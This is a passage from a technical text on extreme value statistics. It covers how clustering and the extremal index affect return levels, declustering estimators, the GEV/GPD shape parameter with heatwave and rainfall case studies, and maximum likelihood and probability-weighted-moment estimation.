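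In one series with θ = 0.5, each day's value is the larger of that day's draw and the previous day's, where the draws are independent and have the same distribution function D. Every very large draw then appears on two successive days, so clusters have two members. Each value has distribution function F = D². The largest of n values is the largest of n + 1 draws, so its distribution function is $D^{n+1}$, or approximately $F^{n/2}$, and it behaves like the maximum of n/2 independent values.

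Clustering does not change the distribution of a single day's value. *Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension* (2024) shows this with a thought experiment. Randomly shuffling the series removes the clusters but keeps the same exceedances, so the GPD and the exceedance rate cannot depend on θ, and the quantile formula needs no correction for clustering.

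The return level does need one, because it concerns the maximum of a year. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison show that clusters, rather than single exceedances, arrive as a Poisson process, with a rate of λθ. Replacing λ by λθ in the calculation above gives

$$z_T=u+\frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{-\log(1-1/T)}{\lambda\theta}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

The table applies this to the river, first with independent days and then with exceedances that come in pairs on average.

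| Quantity | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances of 50 per year | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Clusters per year | 7.3 | 3.65 |
| GEV location μ of the yearly maximum | 72.0 | 63.8 |
| GEV scale σ of the yearly maximum | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.9999 quantile of a daily flow | 119.9 | 119.9 |
| 100-year level | 143.2 | 130.3 |

Accounting for the clustering lowers the 100-year level from about 143 to about 130. An analyst who ignored it would design for 143, which has a return period of about 200 years on the clustered river. A daily quantile taken from a GEV fitted to maxima needs the opposite correction, as in the earlier block maxima example. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak–over–threshold approach*, give both conversions and note that estimates of θ are often quite variable, so each method is simplest for the quantity it estimates without θ.

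Clustering also makes the meaning of a "100-year event" less clear. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison consider a level that single observations exceed ten times in 1,000 years on average. If θ = 1, the chance of no exceedance in the next century is 37%. If θ = 1/10, the ten exceedances tend to come together, and that chance rises to about 90%. A dike that fails at the first exceedance is therefore much safer when exceedances cluster. An insurer who pays for every exceedance faces the same average cost in both cases, but clustering makes the losses rarer and larger.

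Strong correlation between neighbouring days does not always make θ small. In an autoregressive series, each value is a fixed multiple ρ of the previous one plus new noise. With heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, θ is 1 − ρ, so ρ = 0.8 gives clusters of five on average. With normal noise, θ is 1 whatever ρ is, because the clusters break up as the threshold rises, but they do so slowly. For such a series, Fawcett and Green (2018), in *Bayesian posterior predictive return levels for environmental extremes*, quote effective values of θ of about 0.71 at the 95% quantile and 0.86 at the 99% quantile. The series still clusters at any threshold an analyst can use in practice, so a θ estimated there would overstate the clustering of much rarer events.

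### Identifying clusters

The most common procedure is *runs declustering*. The analyst chooses a run length r and ends a cluster once r successive observations fall below the threshold. Dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances gives the runs estimate of θ.

Suppose that the flow exceeds the threshold on days 10, 11, 23, 24, 27, 62, 63, 153 and 173. With r = 3, day 27 belongs to the same cluster as days 23 and 24 because only two days separate it from day 24. This gives five clusters and an estimate of θ of 5/9, or 0.56. With r = 2, day 27 becomes a separate cluster and the estimate rises to 0.67. With r = 15, the first five exceedances merge, leaving four clusters and an estimate of 0.44.

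The blocks estimator instead divides the record into blocks and treats all exceedances in a block as one cluster. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison cite 1994 calculations by Smith and Weissman which suggest that it has more bias than the runs estimator.

*Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, a set of lecture notes, applies the runs method to squared daily returns of the FTSE 100 share index. With the threshold at the 95% quantile and r = 10, there are 429 exceedances in 134 clusters, so θ = 0.31. Dividing each return by the standard deviation of the 20 or so returns around it removed nearly all of the clustering, which therefore came from the market's changing volatility. Daily rainfall in south-west England from 1914 to 1962 gave a θ close to 1 at high thresholds. Wet spells there last several days, but the most extreme days tend to be isolated.

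Christopher Ferro and Johan Segers published a method in 2003 that needs no run length. It uses the times T between successive exceedances. If an exceedance is the last of its cluster, which has probability θ, the wait for the next one is long and approximately exponential. Otherwise the next one follows almost at once. Measure time in units of the average gap between exceedances. In the limit, the wait is then zero with probability 1 − θ and exponential with mean 1/θ with probability θ. Its mean is θ × 1/θ = 1 and its mean square is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ. So θ equals twice the squared mean of the waits divided by their mean square, and the analyst can estimate both from the data. The resulting *intervals estimator*, with a small correction because real gaps are whole numbers of days, is

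$$\hat\theta=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{2\left[\sum_i (T_i-1)\right]^2}{(k-1)\sum_i (T_i-1)(T_i-2)}\right\},$$

where the sums run over the k − 1 gaps between k exceedances. This version applies whenever the longest gap is more than two days. If no gap is longer than that, the formula uses the plain T_i throughout.

The nine exceedances above have gaps of 1, 12, 1, 3, 35, 1, 90 and 20 days. The sum of T − 1 is 155 and the sum of (T − 1)(T − 2) is 9,408, so the estimate is 2 × 155²/(8 × 9,408), or 0.64. The estimate can also be used to decluster the data. If 64% of the eight gaps separate clusters, that is about five gaps, and taking the five longest gives six clusters, as with r = 2. R Documentation's *Extremal index estimation and automatic declustering* describes software that follows these steps and then fits the GPD to the cluster maxima.

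The intervals estimator still treats a gap of three or four days within one storm as a short wait between storms. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* reduces this problem by subtracting a fixed number K from every gap, setting negative results to zero, and estimating θ from these *K-gaps* by maximum likelihood. It also provides a test of whether the K-gaps fit the mixture of zeros and exponential waits. In one of its simulated series, the true θ was 0.25 and exceedances in a cluster recurred several steps apart. The test rejected K of 5 or less at most thresholds, and those values of K also gave substantially high estimates of θ. With suitable K, the method generally had lower bias and RMSE than the intervals estimator over 1,000 repetitions for each of three types of series.

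Fawcett and Walshaw (2016), in *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes*, compared these and other estimators on simulated series of 10,000 values. The K-gaps estimator did best when they used the optimal K, and the runs estimator had a larger RMSE than the others and was very sensitive to the run length. They still recommend the intervals estimator, because a good K may be hard to find in practice and the intervals estimator is automatic once the threshold is fixed.

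In 1993 Gomes proposed using the shuffling argument to estimate θ. The analyst fits one GEV to the block maxima of the series and another to the block maxima of a shuffled copy, for which θ is 1. By the conversion rule, the first scale is θ^ξ times the second. In the river example the scales would be 11.4 and 12.2, and raising their ratio to the power 1/ξ = 10 gives θ = 0.5. This power magnifies errors, so a 2% error in the ratio changes the estimate of θ by about a fifth.

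### Cluster peaks or all exceedances

The traditional way to handle clusters is to keep only the highest value in each, the peak, and fit the GPD to the peaks as if they were independent. Fawcett and Walshaw reserve the name "peaks over threshold" for this practice. With this method, standard errors are computed in the usual way, and the return level is calculated using the rate of clusters.

The method is correct in the limit of a high threshold. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison explain that the peak of a cluster then has the same distribution as an exceedance picked at random. A peak is the largest value in its cluster, but large clusters contribute more exceedances to the pool than small ones, and these two effects cancel.

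Analysts often group threshold exceedances into clusters and fit the GPD only to the cluster peaks, but they rarely know where the clusters begin and end. Fawcett and Walshaw (2007), in *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes*, simulated clustered series and found that fitting only the peaks could seriously bias both the GPD parameters and the return levels. The bias appeared with every declustering scheme they tried and for every type of tail. Fitting the GPD to all exceedances made the bias negligible. In sea-surge data from south-west England, comparing the two fits suggested that using only the peaks underestimated long-period return levels.

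An extreme case shows one way this can happen. Suppose that excesses are independent and exponential with mean 1, so that ξ is 0, and that an overlong run length joins them in pairs. The larger of two such excesses has mean 1.5 and variance 1.25. The GPD with this mean and variance has ξ = −0.4 and σ_u = 2.1, which puts an upper bound of 5.25 on the excess, although the true tail has no bound. Keeping only the larger value of each pair removes many small excesses and hardly any large ones, so the remaining values resemble a sample from a bounded distribution. In practice, declustering joins far fewer unrelated exceedances, so the bias is smaller.

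Fitting only the peaks also discards data. Fawcett and Walshaw (2012), in *Estimating return levels from serially dependent extremes*, report that fitting all excesses gave more accurate and more precise return levels than fitting peaks, provided θ was estimated well. In the 2016 simulations, return levels from all excesses were also less biased than those from peaks, by a margin that grew with the return period, and their RMSE was smaller for every return period studied except ten years.

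*Sea-surge and wind speed extremes* (2016) also analysed sea surges at Newlyn in Cornwall, which gauges recorded every three hours from 1999 to 2001. The 95% interval for the 50-year surge was 0.80 to 2.09 metres using peaks at least 30 hours apart, and 0.71 to 1.02 metres using all exceedances and the intervals estimator. Part of the difference in width may come from how the intervals were calculated, since the paper used the shape of the likelihood for the peaks and a bootstrap for all exceedances. Three years is also a very short record for estimating a 50-year level, and a narrow interval does not account for the possibility that those years were unusual.

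Fitting all exceedances treats dependent values as independent, but this does little harm to the estimates themselves. They depend on averages over the excesses, which in a long series still approach the right values when neighbouring days are correlated. Bücher and Zhou note that dependence leaves the bias of most estimators unchanged but usually increases their variance.

The ordinary standard errors, however, are too small. If the river's 200 exceedances were 100 pairs of identical values, they would contain only as much information as 100 independent values, and the true standard errors would be 1.41 times those from the formula for independent data. Fawcett and Walshaw's 2007 paper inflated the standard errors to allow for dependence, and in their simulations the inflated values closely matched the actual scatter of the estimates.

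A *block bootstrap*, which resamples contiguous stretches of the record much longer than any cluster, serves the same purpose. If each repetition re-estimates θ, the spread of the resulting return levels also includes the uncertainty in θ.

The case against using only cluster peaks is therefore strong for return levels, and stronger for the marginal quantile, where the analyst does not need to identify clusters. Most of this evidence comes from Fawcett and Walshaw, but *Stable sums to infer high return levels of multivariate rainfall time series* (2021) also names the bias in marginal estimates from cluster peaks as a reason to look for other methods. It avoids both θ and declustering by modelling sums over blocks instead of maxima. In hydrology, Volpi (2019) objects that annual maxima and independent peaks both waste data, and investigates estimating return periods from the full daily series.

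A more ambitious option is to model the dependence itself. Fawcett and Green describe a model in which each value depends only on the one before it. A parameter α measures the strength of this dependence, from near 0 for complete dependence to 1 for independence, and a single likelihood includes both α and the GPD parameters. A fitted cubic polynomial then converts α to the extremal index θ. For example, α = 0.5 gives θ of about 0.33, or an average cluster size of about three. This approach uses every exceedance and yields correct uncertainties if the dependence model is right, which the analyst must also check.

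Seasons need separate treatment, because a threshold that suits January may be one that July never reaches. Fawcett and Green analysed hourly wind gusts at Yeovilton in south-west England from 2003 to 2012 with a separate threshold, GPD and θ for each calendar month. The level with return period T then solves

$$\prod_{m=1}^{12}F_m(x)^{\,n_m\theta_m}=1-\frac{1}{T},$$

where $F_m$ is the distribution of a single observation in month m above that month's threshold, and $n_m$ is the number of observations in the month. The approach makes use of strong summer gusts that a winter threshold would exclude. It is reasonable for British wind, since the same alternation of high- and low-pressure systems causes most storms all year round and only their severity changes.

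## The shape parameter

The GEV and the GPD share the shape parameter ξ. In a long extrapolation, ξ matters more than the location, the scale or the exceedance rate, and it is the hardest of the four to estimate.

### Bounded, exponential and power-law tails

A negative ξ means that the tail ends at a finite point. If a bus runs every ten minutes, someone who arrives at a random moment waits between 0 and 10 minutes, uniformly distributed. After six minutes, the remaining wait is uniform between 0 and 4 minutes, which is a GPD with ξ = −1. Yearly maximum temperatures usually have a negative ξ closer to zero. A lender's loss also has a finite limit, the amount of the loan.

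When ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, so raising the level by a fixed amount always multiplies the probability of exceeding it by the same factor. The wait for the next call at a switchboard behaves this way. Normal and lognormal distributions also have ξ = 0 in the limit, as do simple risk models that assume normal returns.

When ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding a large x falls as a power law, in proportion to $x^{-1/\xi}$. If ξ = 0.25, doubling x divides the probability by only 2⁴ = 16. Daily losses on shares usually have ξ between about 0.2 and 0.5. The largest private fortunes have heavier tails, with ξ around 0.67 in the United States.

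The estimated shape parameter can be zero or positive even when the quantity has a physical limit. An investor who has not borrowed cannot lose more than 100% on a share, but daily losses lie so far below that limit that a power law describes them well over the range of the data.

Older texts treat the reversed Weibull (ξ < 0), Gumbel (ξ = 0) and Fréchet (ξ > 0) cases as separate distributions for maxima. Many hydrological texts reverse the sign of ξ, so readers should check which convention a paper uses.

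When ξ is negative, the GEV has an upper bound at μ − σ/ξ. For μ = 100, σ = 20 and ξ = −0.1, the bound is 300. The GPD has the same upper bound at every threshold u, because substituting σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ) into its bound u − σ_u/ξ gives μ − σ/ξ. The bound is very sensitive to ξ. With the same μ and σ, it is 500 for ξ = −0.05 and 200 for ξ = −0.2. When ξ is positive, μ − σ/ξ is a lower bound on the maxima instead, which seldom matters in practice.

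Heavy tails also make some averages infinite. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under the curve of its exceedance probability, and the area under $x^{-1/\xi}$ is finite only if 1/ξ is greater than 1. By the same argument, the average of $x^r$ is finite only if r < 1/ξ. The variance is therefore finite only if ξ < 0.5, and the mean only if ξ < 1. The GPD's mean excess, σ_u/(1 − ξ), grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. For σ_u = 10 it is about 11 at ξ = 0.1, 20 at ξ = 0.5 and 100 at ξ = 0.9.

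When ξ ≥ 1, the average of a sample tends to rise as data accumulate because a few enormous values dominate it, so an insurer could not set a premium from it. Quantiles are finite for every ξ, which means a one-in-10,000 loss is well defined even when the average loss beyond it is infinite.

### How the shape controls extrapolation

The table gives T-block return levels for μ = 100 and σ = 20.

| Shape ξ | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
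|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 140 | 174 | 200 | 220 |
| 0 | 145 | 192 | 238 | 284 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 217 | 299 | 402 |
| 0.2 | 157 | 251 | 398 | 631 |

The return levels for the four shapes differ by at most 17 units at ten blocks, where a record of ordinary length provides plenty of data. At 10,000 blocks the highest level is almost three times the lowest. All four distributions can therefore fit a record of 50 maxima tolerably well, so such a record can leave the levels at long return periods almost undetermined.

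For long return periods, the return-level formula is approximately

$$z_T\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\,T^{\xi}.$$

If ξ = 0.2, each tenfold increase in T multiplies the level's distance above μ − σ/ξ by 10^0.2, or 1.58. If ξ = 0, it raises the level by σ log 10, which is 46 here. If ξ = −0.1, it moves the level about a fifth of the remaining distance to its upper bound.

The shape has an even larger effect on the return period of a fixed level. A value of 250 has a return period of 98 blocks if ξ = 0.2, 270 if ξ = 0.1, about 1,800 if ξ = 0 and about one million if ξ = −0.1. A value of 250 is impossible if ξ = −0.2.

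### The shape at finite levels

At a finite threshold or block length, a GPD or GEV often fits better with a ξ that differs from the limiting value, and statisticians call this a *penultimate approximation*. Belzile and Davison give a formula for it, which goes back to work by Richard Smith in 1987. Let F be the distribution function of the data, f its density, and

$$r(y)=\frac{1-F(y)}{f(y)}.$$

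For exceedances of a threshold u, the suitable shape is the slope of r at u, and the scale is r(u). For exponential data, r is constant, so the shape is zero at every threshold.

For standard normal data the slope is u r(u) − 1, which is always negative. It is −0.127 at the level that one observation in 100 exceeds, −0.060 at one in 10,000, −0.039 at one in a million and −0.026 at one in a billion. The slope tends to zero as u increases, but too slowly for any data set to come near that limit.

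Belzile and Davison give the corresponding formula for block maxima. If each day is an independent standard normal draw, yearly maxima have a penultimate location of 2.78, a scale of 0.324 and a shape of −0.096. The true 100-year level is 4.03, compared with 3.98 from the GEV with these values and 4.27 from a Gumbel distribution with the same location and scale. The true 1,000-year level is 4.55, compared with 4.42 from the GEV and 5.02 from the Gumbel. The GEV is slightly too low because extrapolation by max-stability keeps the shape at −0.096, while the best value for ten-year maxima is −0.068.

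For some distributions, the shape parameter approaches zero from above. Suppose that an observation exceeds x with probability $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$, a tail lighter than any power law but heavier than an exponential. The limiting shape is zero, but the penultimate shape at the level exceeded once in t observations is 1/log t, which is 0.217 for t = 100 and 0.072 for t = one million. Extrapolating from the level for t = 100 to the level for t = one million gives 292 with ξ = 0.217 and 106 with ξ = 0. The true value is 191, so neither shape gives an accurate estimate.

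Daily rainfall may be a case of this kind. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, took two distributions that fit wet-day rainfall well and matched both to the typical statistics of more than ten thousand records, including 87 wet days a year. One has a power-law tail, and the GEV shape of its yearly maxima agreed with the theoretical value to within 0.01. The other has a limiting shape of zero, but a GEV with ξ = 0.10 described its yearly maxima much better than a Gumbel, which severely underestimated the rare levels. Convergence to the Gumbel was still unsatisfactory for maxima of ten million values. At long return periods, however, the GEV overestimated the levels.

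### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records by several degrees in the north-western United States and western Canada. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took each year's highest value. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

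Their GEV has a constant scale and shape and a location that rises in proportion to the global mean temperature. It fit the data up to 2020 very well, with ξ of about −0.4. Its upper bound in the climate of 2021 was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, so the heatwave was impossible under the model. They then tried two other ways of fitting the same GEV.

| Data and condition | Shape ξ | Return period of 39.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
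| Up to 2020 | about −0.4 | infinite |
| Up to 2020, rejecting any fit with a bound below 39.7 °C | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Including 2021 | −0.5 to 0.0 (95% interval) | about 1,000 years, at least 100 |

A modest change in ξ moves the bound a long way. With a scale of 1.6 °C, the bound lies 4 °C above the location if ξ = −0.4 and 8 °C above it if ξ = −0.2. The second fit gave the event a nonzero probability but, as a result, matched the earlier years noticeably worse than the first.

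Philip and colleagues used the third fit for their main estimate, although they considered none of the three fully satisfactory. Including the event can bias the result, because researchers choose to study a place when something extreme has happened there. Philip and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the area's boundaries according to population and terrain. They also pointed out that about 60 heatwaves covering this much area would fit on the world's land, so an event with a 1,000-year return period in one place would occur somewhere about once in 15 years.

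The third fit assumes that the 2021 value came from the same distribution as the other years and was a very unlikely draw. Alternatively, some feedback may have amplified the heat in a way that earlier years had not shown. A separate analysis of individual weather stations favours the feedback explanation, because adding the 2021 values lowered the p-values of goodness-of-fit tests from generally above 0.2 to below 0.05 at many stations. The meteorology gives some support to the chance explanation. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that past heatwaves shared similar ingredients, and that the 2021 event differed in the exceptional size of several of them.

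Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, suspected that the low bounds came from fitting each station or regional average on its own. They fitted four models to yearly summer maxima from 438 stations between 1950 and 2020, and counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated bound:

- **Separate fits, with a trend for greenhouse gases:** 38% of stations.
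- **Separate fits that also include El Niño, drought and urbanisation:** 28%.
- **GEV parameters that vary smoothly across the region:** 10.3%.
- **The same, plus a model of how one heatwave affects many stations at once:** 3.4%.

Much of the improvement came from pooling information across neighbouring stations. With at most 71 years of data, the estimate of ξ from a single station is very uncertain, and pooling raised the bounds across the region. Under the last model, the 95% interval for the bound contained the 2021 temperature at every station.

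This test is weaker than a real forecast. The team did not fit the models to the 2021 data, but they designed them after the heatwave, and leaving out urbanisation raised the last figure from 3.4% to 9.4%. A bound above 39.7 °C means such a temperature is possible, but not necessarily likely. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of climate-model simulations in which comparably extreme heat occurred about once in 100,000 years.

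A fitted upper bound is therefore a poor safety limit, because it extrapolates to an infinite return period and depends on the least certain parameter.

### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

In December 1999 more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. The disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that simple extreme value techniques had given no particular cause for concern beforehand. The usual simple technique for rainfall was to fit a Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape parameter ξ at zero.

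That choice has a large effect on estimated return periods. Suppose, in round numbers, that yearly maximum rainfall has μ = 50 and σ = 22 millimetres. Under a Gumbel distribution (ξ = 0), the largest of 50 yearly maxima is typically about 144 millimetres, roughly a third of the 1999 total, and a day with 410 millimetres has a return period of about 13 million years. That return period falls to about 16,000 years if ξ = 0.1 and about 1,400 years if ξ = 0.2. Fifty yearly maxima are too few to distinguish reliably between these values of ξ.

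Uncertainty about ξ by itself makes such an event more likely. If the three shapes are equally plausible, the yearly probability of 410 millimetres is the average of their three probabilities, which corresponds to a return period of about 3,900 years. The middle shape alone gives 16,000 years. The difference arises because the heaviest tail contributes nearly all of the average. A return period calculated only from the best estimate of ξ leaves out this effect.

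Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the record from before the disaster. They used all the available data, accounted for uncertainty, interpreted the limit theorems with care and allowed for changes over time. They concluded that the event was much more plausible than it had appeared in earlier analyses. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (2003) used a Bayesian model, which averages over uncertain parameters, and also found that the event had a "sizeable probability". The result was broadly the same for rainfall totals over several days.

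Both analyses came after the disaster, so they do not prove that anyone would have chosen the right model beforehand. Estimating ξ from the data does not guarantee a reliable forecast either. The two GPD fits to Venezuelan rainfall described earlier both did this and differed only in their thresholds, yet they gave return periods of 600 years and 30 million years.

### The dispute over a shape of zero for rainfall

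Engineers preferred the Gumbel distribution because it has only two parameters, plots as a straight line on suitably scaled paper, and is the limit for many distributions common in hydrology. In *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, Koutsoyiannis (2004) argued that it is the wrong model for rainfall. Convergence to the Gumbel can be extremely slow, and small changes in the rainfall distribution over time can produce a positive ξ in the limit. Simulations also showed that a positive ξ can look like zero in records of 20 to 50 years, which could explain why the Gumbel had seemed adequate for so long.

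The second part tested the argument on 169 rainfall records from Europe and the United States, each with 100 to 154 years of data. The estimated ξ was positive in 91% of the records with maximum likelihood and in 92% with L-moments, and both methods gave an average of 0.103. The L-moments estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.37, but estimates from synthetic records with a single shape varied in much the same way. Koutsoyiannis therefore proposed a shape of 0.15 for all regions, which makes the GEV as simple to fit as the Gumbel.

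The choice between the Gumbel and GEV distributions matters little for return periods below 50 years, so it doesn't affect most urban drains. But for Athens, with 143 yearly maxima, the Gumbel estimate of the 20,000-year daily rainfall was half the GEV estimate. Some European dams have design return periods of about that length.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis extended the test to 15,137 records from around the world, with 40 to 163 yearly maxima each. The estimated shape was positive in about 80% of the records. The average estimate rose with record length, from 0.077 for records of 40 to 50 years to 0.116 for those of at least 121 years, and the share of positive estimates rose from 72% to 91%. They extrapolated this pattern to an infinite record and estimated that the true shapes follow a normal distribution with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.045, so nearly all of them would be positive.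 The shape would then vary within a narrow range, whereas Koutsoyiannis had proposed that it was constant.

They turned this into a correction for an estimate $\hat\xi$ from n years of data:

$$\tilde\xi=0.114+\frac{0.045}{s_n}\left(\hat\xi-m_n\right),$$

where $m_n=0.114-0.69\,n^{-0.98}$ is the average estimate at that record length and $s_n=0.045+1.27\,n^{-0.70}$ is the standard deviation of the estimates. For 50 years, m is 0.099 and s is 0.127, so an estimate of −0.1 becomes 0.04 and an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.19. The correction removes nearly two thirds of each deviation from the average, because most of the scatter at that length is sampling error.

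The best argument for fixing ξ is that it lowers the variance. The table shows the trade-off for 50 yearly maxima with σ = 20. The standard errors come from large-sample theory for maximum likelihood, assuming the true distribution is Gumbel. The last row compares a GEV with ξ = 0.114 to a Gumbel with the same mean and second L-moment (a measure of spread).

| Quantity | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
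|---|---|---|
| Standard error with ξ fixed at 0 | 11 | 16 |
| Standard error with ξ estimated | 20 | 45 |
| Bias from fixing ξ at 0 if the true ξ is 0.114 | −16 | −54 |

With 50 years of data, the Gumbel can estimate a 100-year level with as small a total error as the GEV, even when it is the wrong model. But its estimates are nearly always too low, and this bias does not shrink as the record grows. Fixing ξ at a typical positive value, or pulling the estimate towards such a value, keeps most of the reduction in variance and avoids most of the bias. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis simulated 15,137 records from each of two models, one with ξ fixed at 0 and the other at 0.114, and the second reproduced the variety of the real records much better.

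A significance test on a single station's record rarely settles whether ξ is zero. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis point out that a record consistent with ξ = 0 is usually also consistent with ξ = 0.01 or −0.01, so failing to reject zero does not show that the Gumbel distribution is correct.

*Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) tried to reconcile the two sides. Serinaldi and Kilsby fitted GPDs to each season's rainfall in 1,898 records from 1970 to 2011, using ten thresholds from the 95% to the 99.5% quantile. As the threshold fell, the estimates of ξ became less scattered and their average settled at a positive value. However, thresholds near the 98% quantile were the only ones at which goodness-of-fit tests rejected the GPD about as often as expected by chance, and these left fewer than two events per season each year. In 113 records from 1900 to 2011, with the threshold held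 at the 98% quantile, estimates from longer records were also less scattered and mostly positive.

Serinaldi and Kilsby accept that the estimates of ξ are positive but doubt that they prove a power-law tail. Low thresholds mix ordinary rain with extreme rain, and the resulting tail can look heavy although it is ultimately exponential, as with $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$. Slow fluctuations in the climate can have a similar effect in long records. Serinaldi and Kilsby still provide formulas to correct ξ for short records, because uncorrected estimates make the predicted extremes systematically too low.

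Climate simulations support the need for such a correction. In 13,000 simulated years of an idealised ocean-covered planet, estimates of ξ and return levels from series shorter than 30 years were generally too low for both rainfall and temperature. Combining many short series did not remove the bias. Unbiased estimates generally needed unbroken series of at least 30 to 50 years, depending on the variable and the latitude.

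## Ways to estimate the parameters and the quantile

With either model, the analyst estimates the parameters from k block maxima or k excesses and then puts the estimates into the return-level or quantile formula. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the shape ξ.

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as k grows. It is *asymptotically normal* if its error in large samples is approximately normal, with a spread that shrinks like 1/√k. The usual standard errors rely on asymptotic normality. Each estimator below has these properties only for some values of ξ.

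### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood (ML) works with the logarithm of the likelihood. For the GPD and excesses $x_1,\dots,x_k$, this is

$$\ell(\sigma_u,\xi)=-k\log\sigma_u-\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\sum_{i=1}^k\log\left(1+\frac{\xi x_i}{\sigma_u}\right).$$

For block maxima $z_1,\dots,z_k$, write $y_i=1+\xi(z_i-\mu)/\sigma$. The GEV version is then

$$\ell(\mu,\sigma,\xi)=-k\log\sigma-\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\sum_{i=1}^k\log y_i-\sum_{i=1}^k y_i^{-1/\xi}.$$

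No formula gives the maximum, so a computer has to search for it. For the GPD, the estimates satisfy two equations, which Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, write as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\log\left(1+\frac{\xi x_i}{\sigma_u}\right)=\xi,\qquad \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{1}{1+\xi x_i/\sigma_u}=\frac{1}{1+\xi}.$$

Given the ratio ξ/σ_u, the left-hand equation gives ξ directly, so the computer needs to search only over that ratio. The estimated shape is exactly zero only when the standard deviation of the excesses equals their mean, as it does for an exponential distribution.

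Drees and colleagues proved that the estimates are asymptotically normal if ξ is above −1/2. The shape estimate has variance (1 + ξ)²/k. At a fixed threshold, the relative error of the scale estimate has variance 2(1 + ξ)/k and covariance −(1 + ξ)/k with the error of the shape estimate.

The river in the earlier example had 200 exceedances, σ_u = 10 and ξ = 0.1. The standard error of the shape is 1.1/√200, or 0.078, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.25. The scale has a standard error of about 10%. An error of 0.078 in the shape alone would move the 0.9999 quantile of 119.9 by about 16, but samples that overestimate the shape tend to underestimate the scale, so the standard error of the quantile is only 12. These formulas assume that the excesses are independent and follow a GPD exactly.

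For the GEV at ξ = 0, the variance of the shape estimate is about 0.48/k, where k is the number of block maxima, so 50 yearly maxima give a standard error of about 0.10.

According to Bücher and Zhou, ML is consistent for ξ above −1 and asymptotically normal for ξ above −1/2 with both models. Negative shapes are difficult because the upper bound of the distribution depends on the parameters. When ξ is below −1, the density rises to infinity at that bound, so a search can increase the likelihood without limit by moving the bound down toward the largest observation.

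If the largest excess is 10 and ξ = −2, the density at 10 is 1.6 when the upper bound is 10.01 and 15.8 when it is 10.0001, while the density at smaller excesses hardly changes. As the bound approaches 10, the likelihood grows without limit, so it has no overall maximum, and its highest values are uninformative about the tail. Software avoids this problem by looking for a local maximum with ξ above −1 or −1/2.

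When the shape parameter is between −1 and −1/2, the maximum likelihood estimates still converge, but their errors are no longer normal, so the usual standard errors are wrong. This rarely matters for rainfall, river flow or share prices, but it can matter for quantities close to a physical limit, such as relative humidity.

Statisticians relied on the large-sample theory for the GEV maximum likelihood estimator long before anyone had fully proved it. Richard Smith's well-known 1985 argument requires certain averages to converge uniformly over parameter values near the true one, but his assumptions ensure only that they converge at each value separately. Bücher and Segers identified this gap in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2016) and supplied a proof for ξ > −1/2. Their result concerned a local maximum of the likelihood. Zhang and Shaby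 proved in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2020) that it is also the unique global maximum. This can hold only if the search excludes ξ < −1, where the likelihood is unbounded.

Small samples are a more common problem. Belzile and Davison warn that ML estimates for the GPD can have a large bias, and Martins and Stedinger found in *Generalized maximum-likelihood generalized extreme-value quantile estimators for hydrologic data* (2000) that ML can produce "absurd" estimates of the GEV shape. With 25 excesses and ξ = 0.1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 for ξ, so an estimate of 0.5 would not be unusual.

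ML extends easily to more complicated models, which is its main advantage over the methods below. An analyst can let the location parameter rise with global temperature, as in the heatwave study, or censor small values, and maximise the new likelihood in the same way.

### Probability weighted moments and L-moments

The method of moments sets the mean and variance of the data equal to the formulas for the model. Squaring the observations gives the largest ones a great deal of influence. Probability weighted moments (PWM) avoid the squares by averaging the observations with weights that depend on their rank. For the GPD the two averages needed are

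$$\alpha_0=E[X]=\frac{\sigma_u}{1-\xi},\qquad \alpha_1=E[X\{1-H(X)\}]=\frac{\sigma_u}{2(2-\xi)}.$$

Solving them for the parameters gives

$$\xi=2-\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_0-2\alpha_1},\qquad \sigma_u=\frac{2\alpha_0\alpha_1}{\alpha_0-2\alpha_1}.$$

The estimate of α₀ is the mean of the excesses. To estimate α₁, we sort the excesses from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by (k − i)/(k − 1), and take the mean of the results. The weights fall from 1 for the smallest excess to 0 for the largest.

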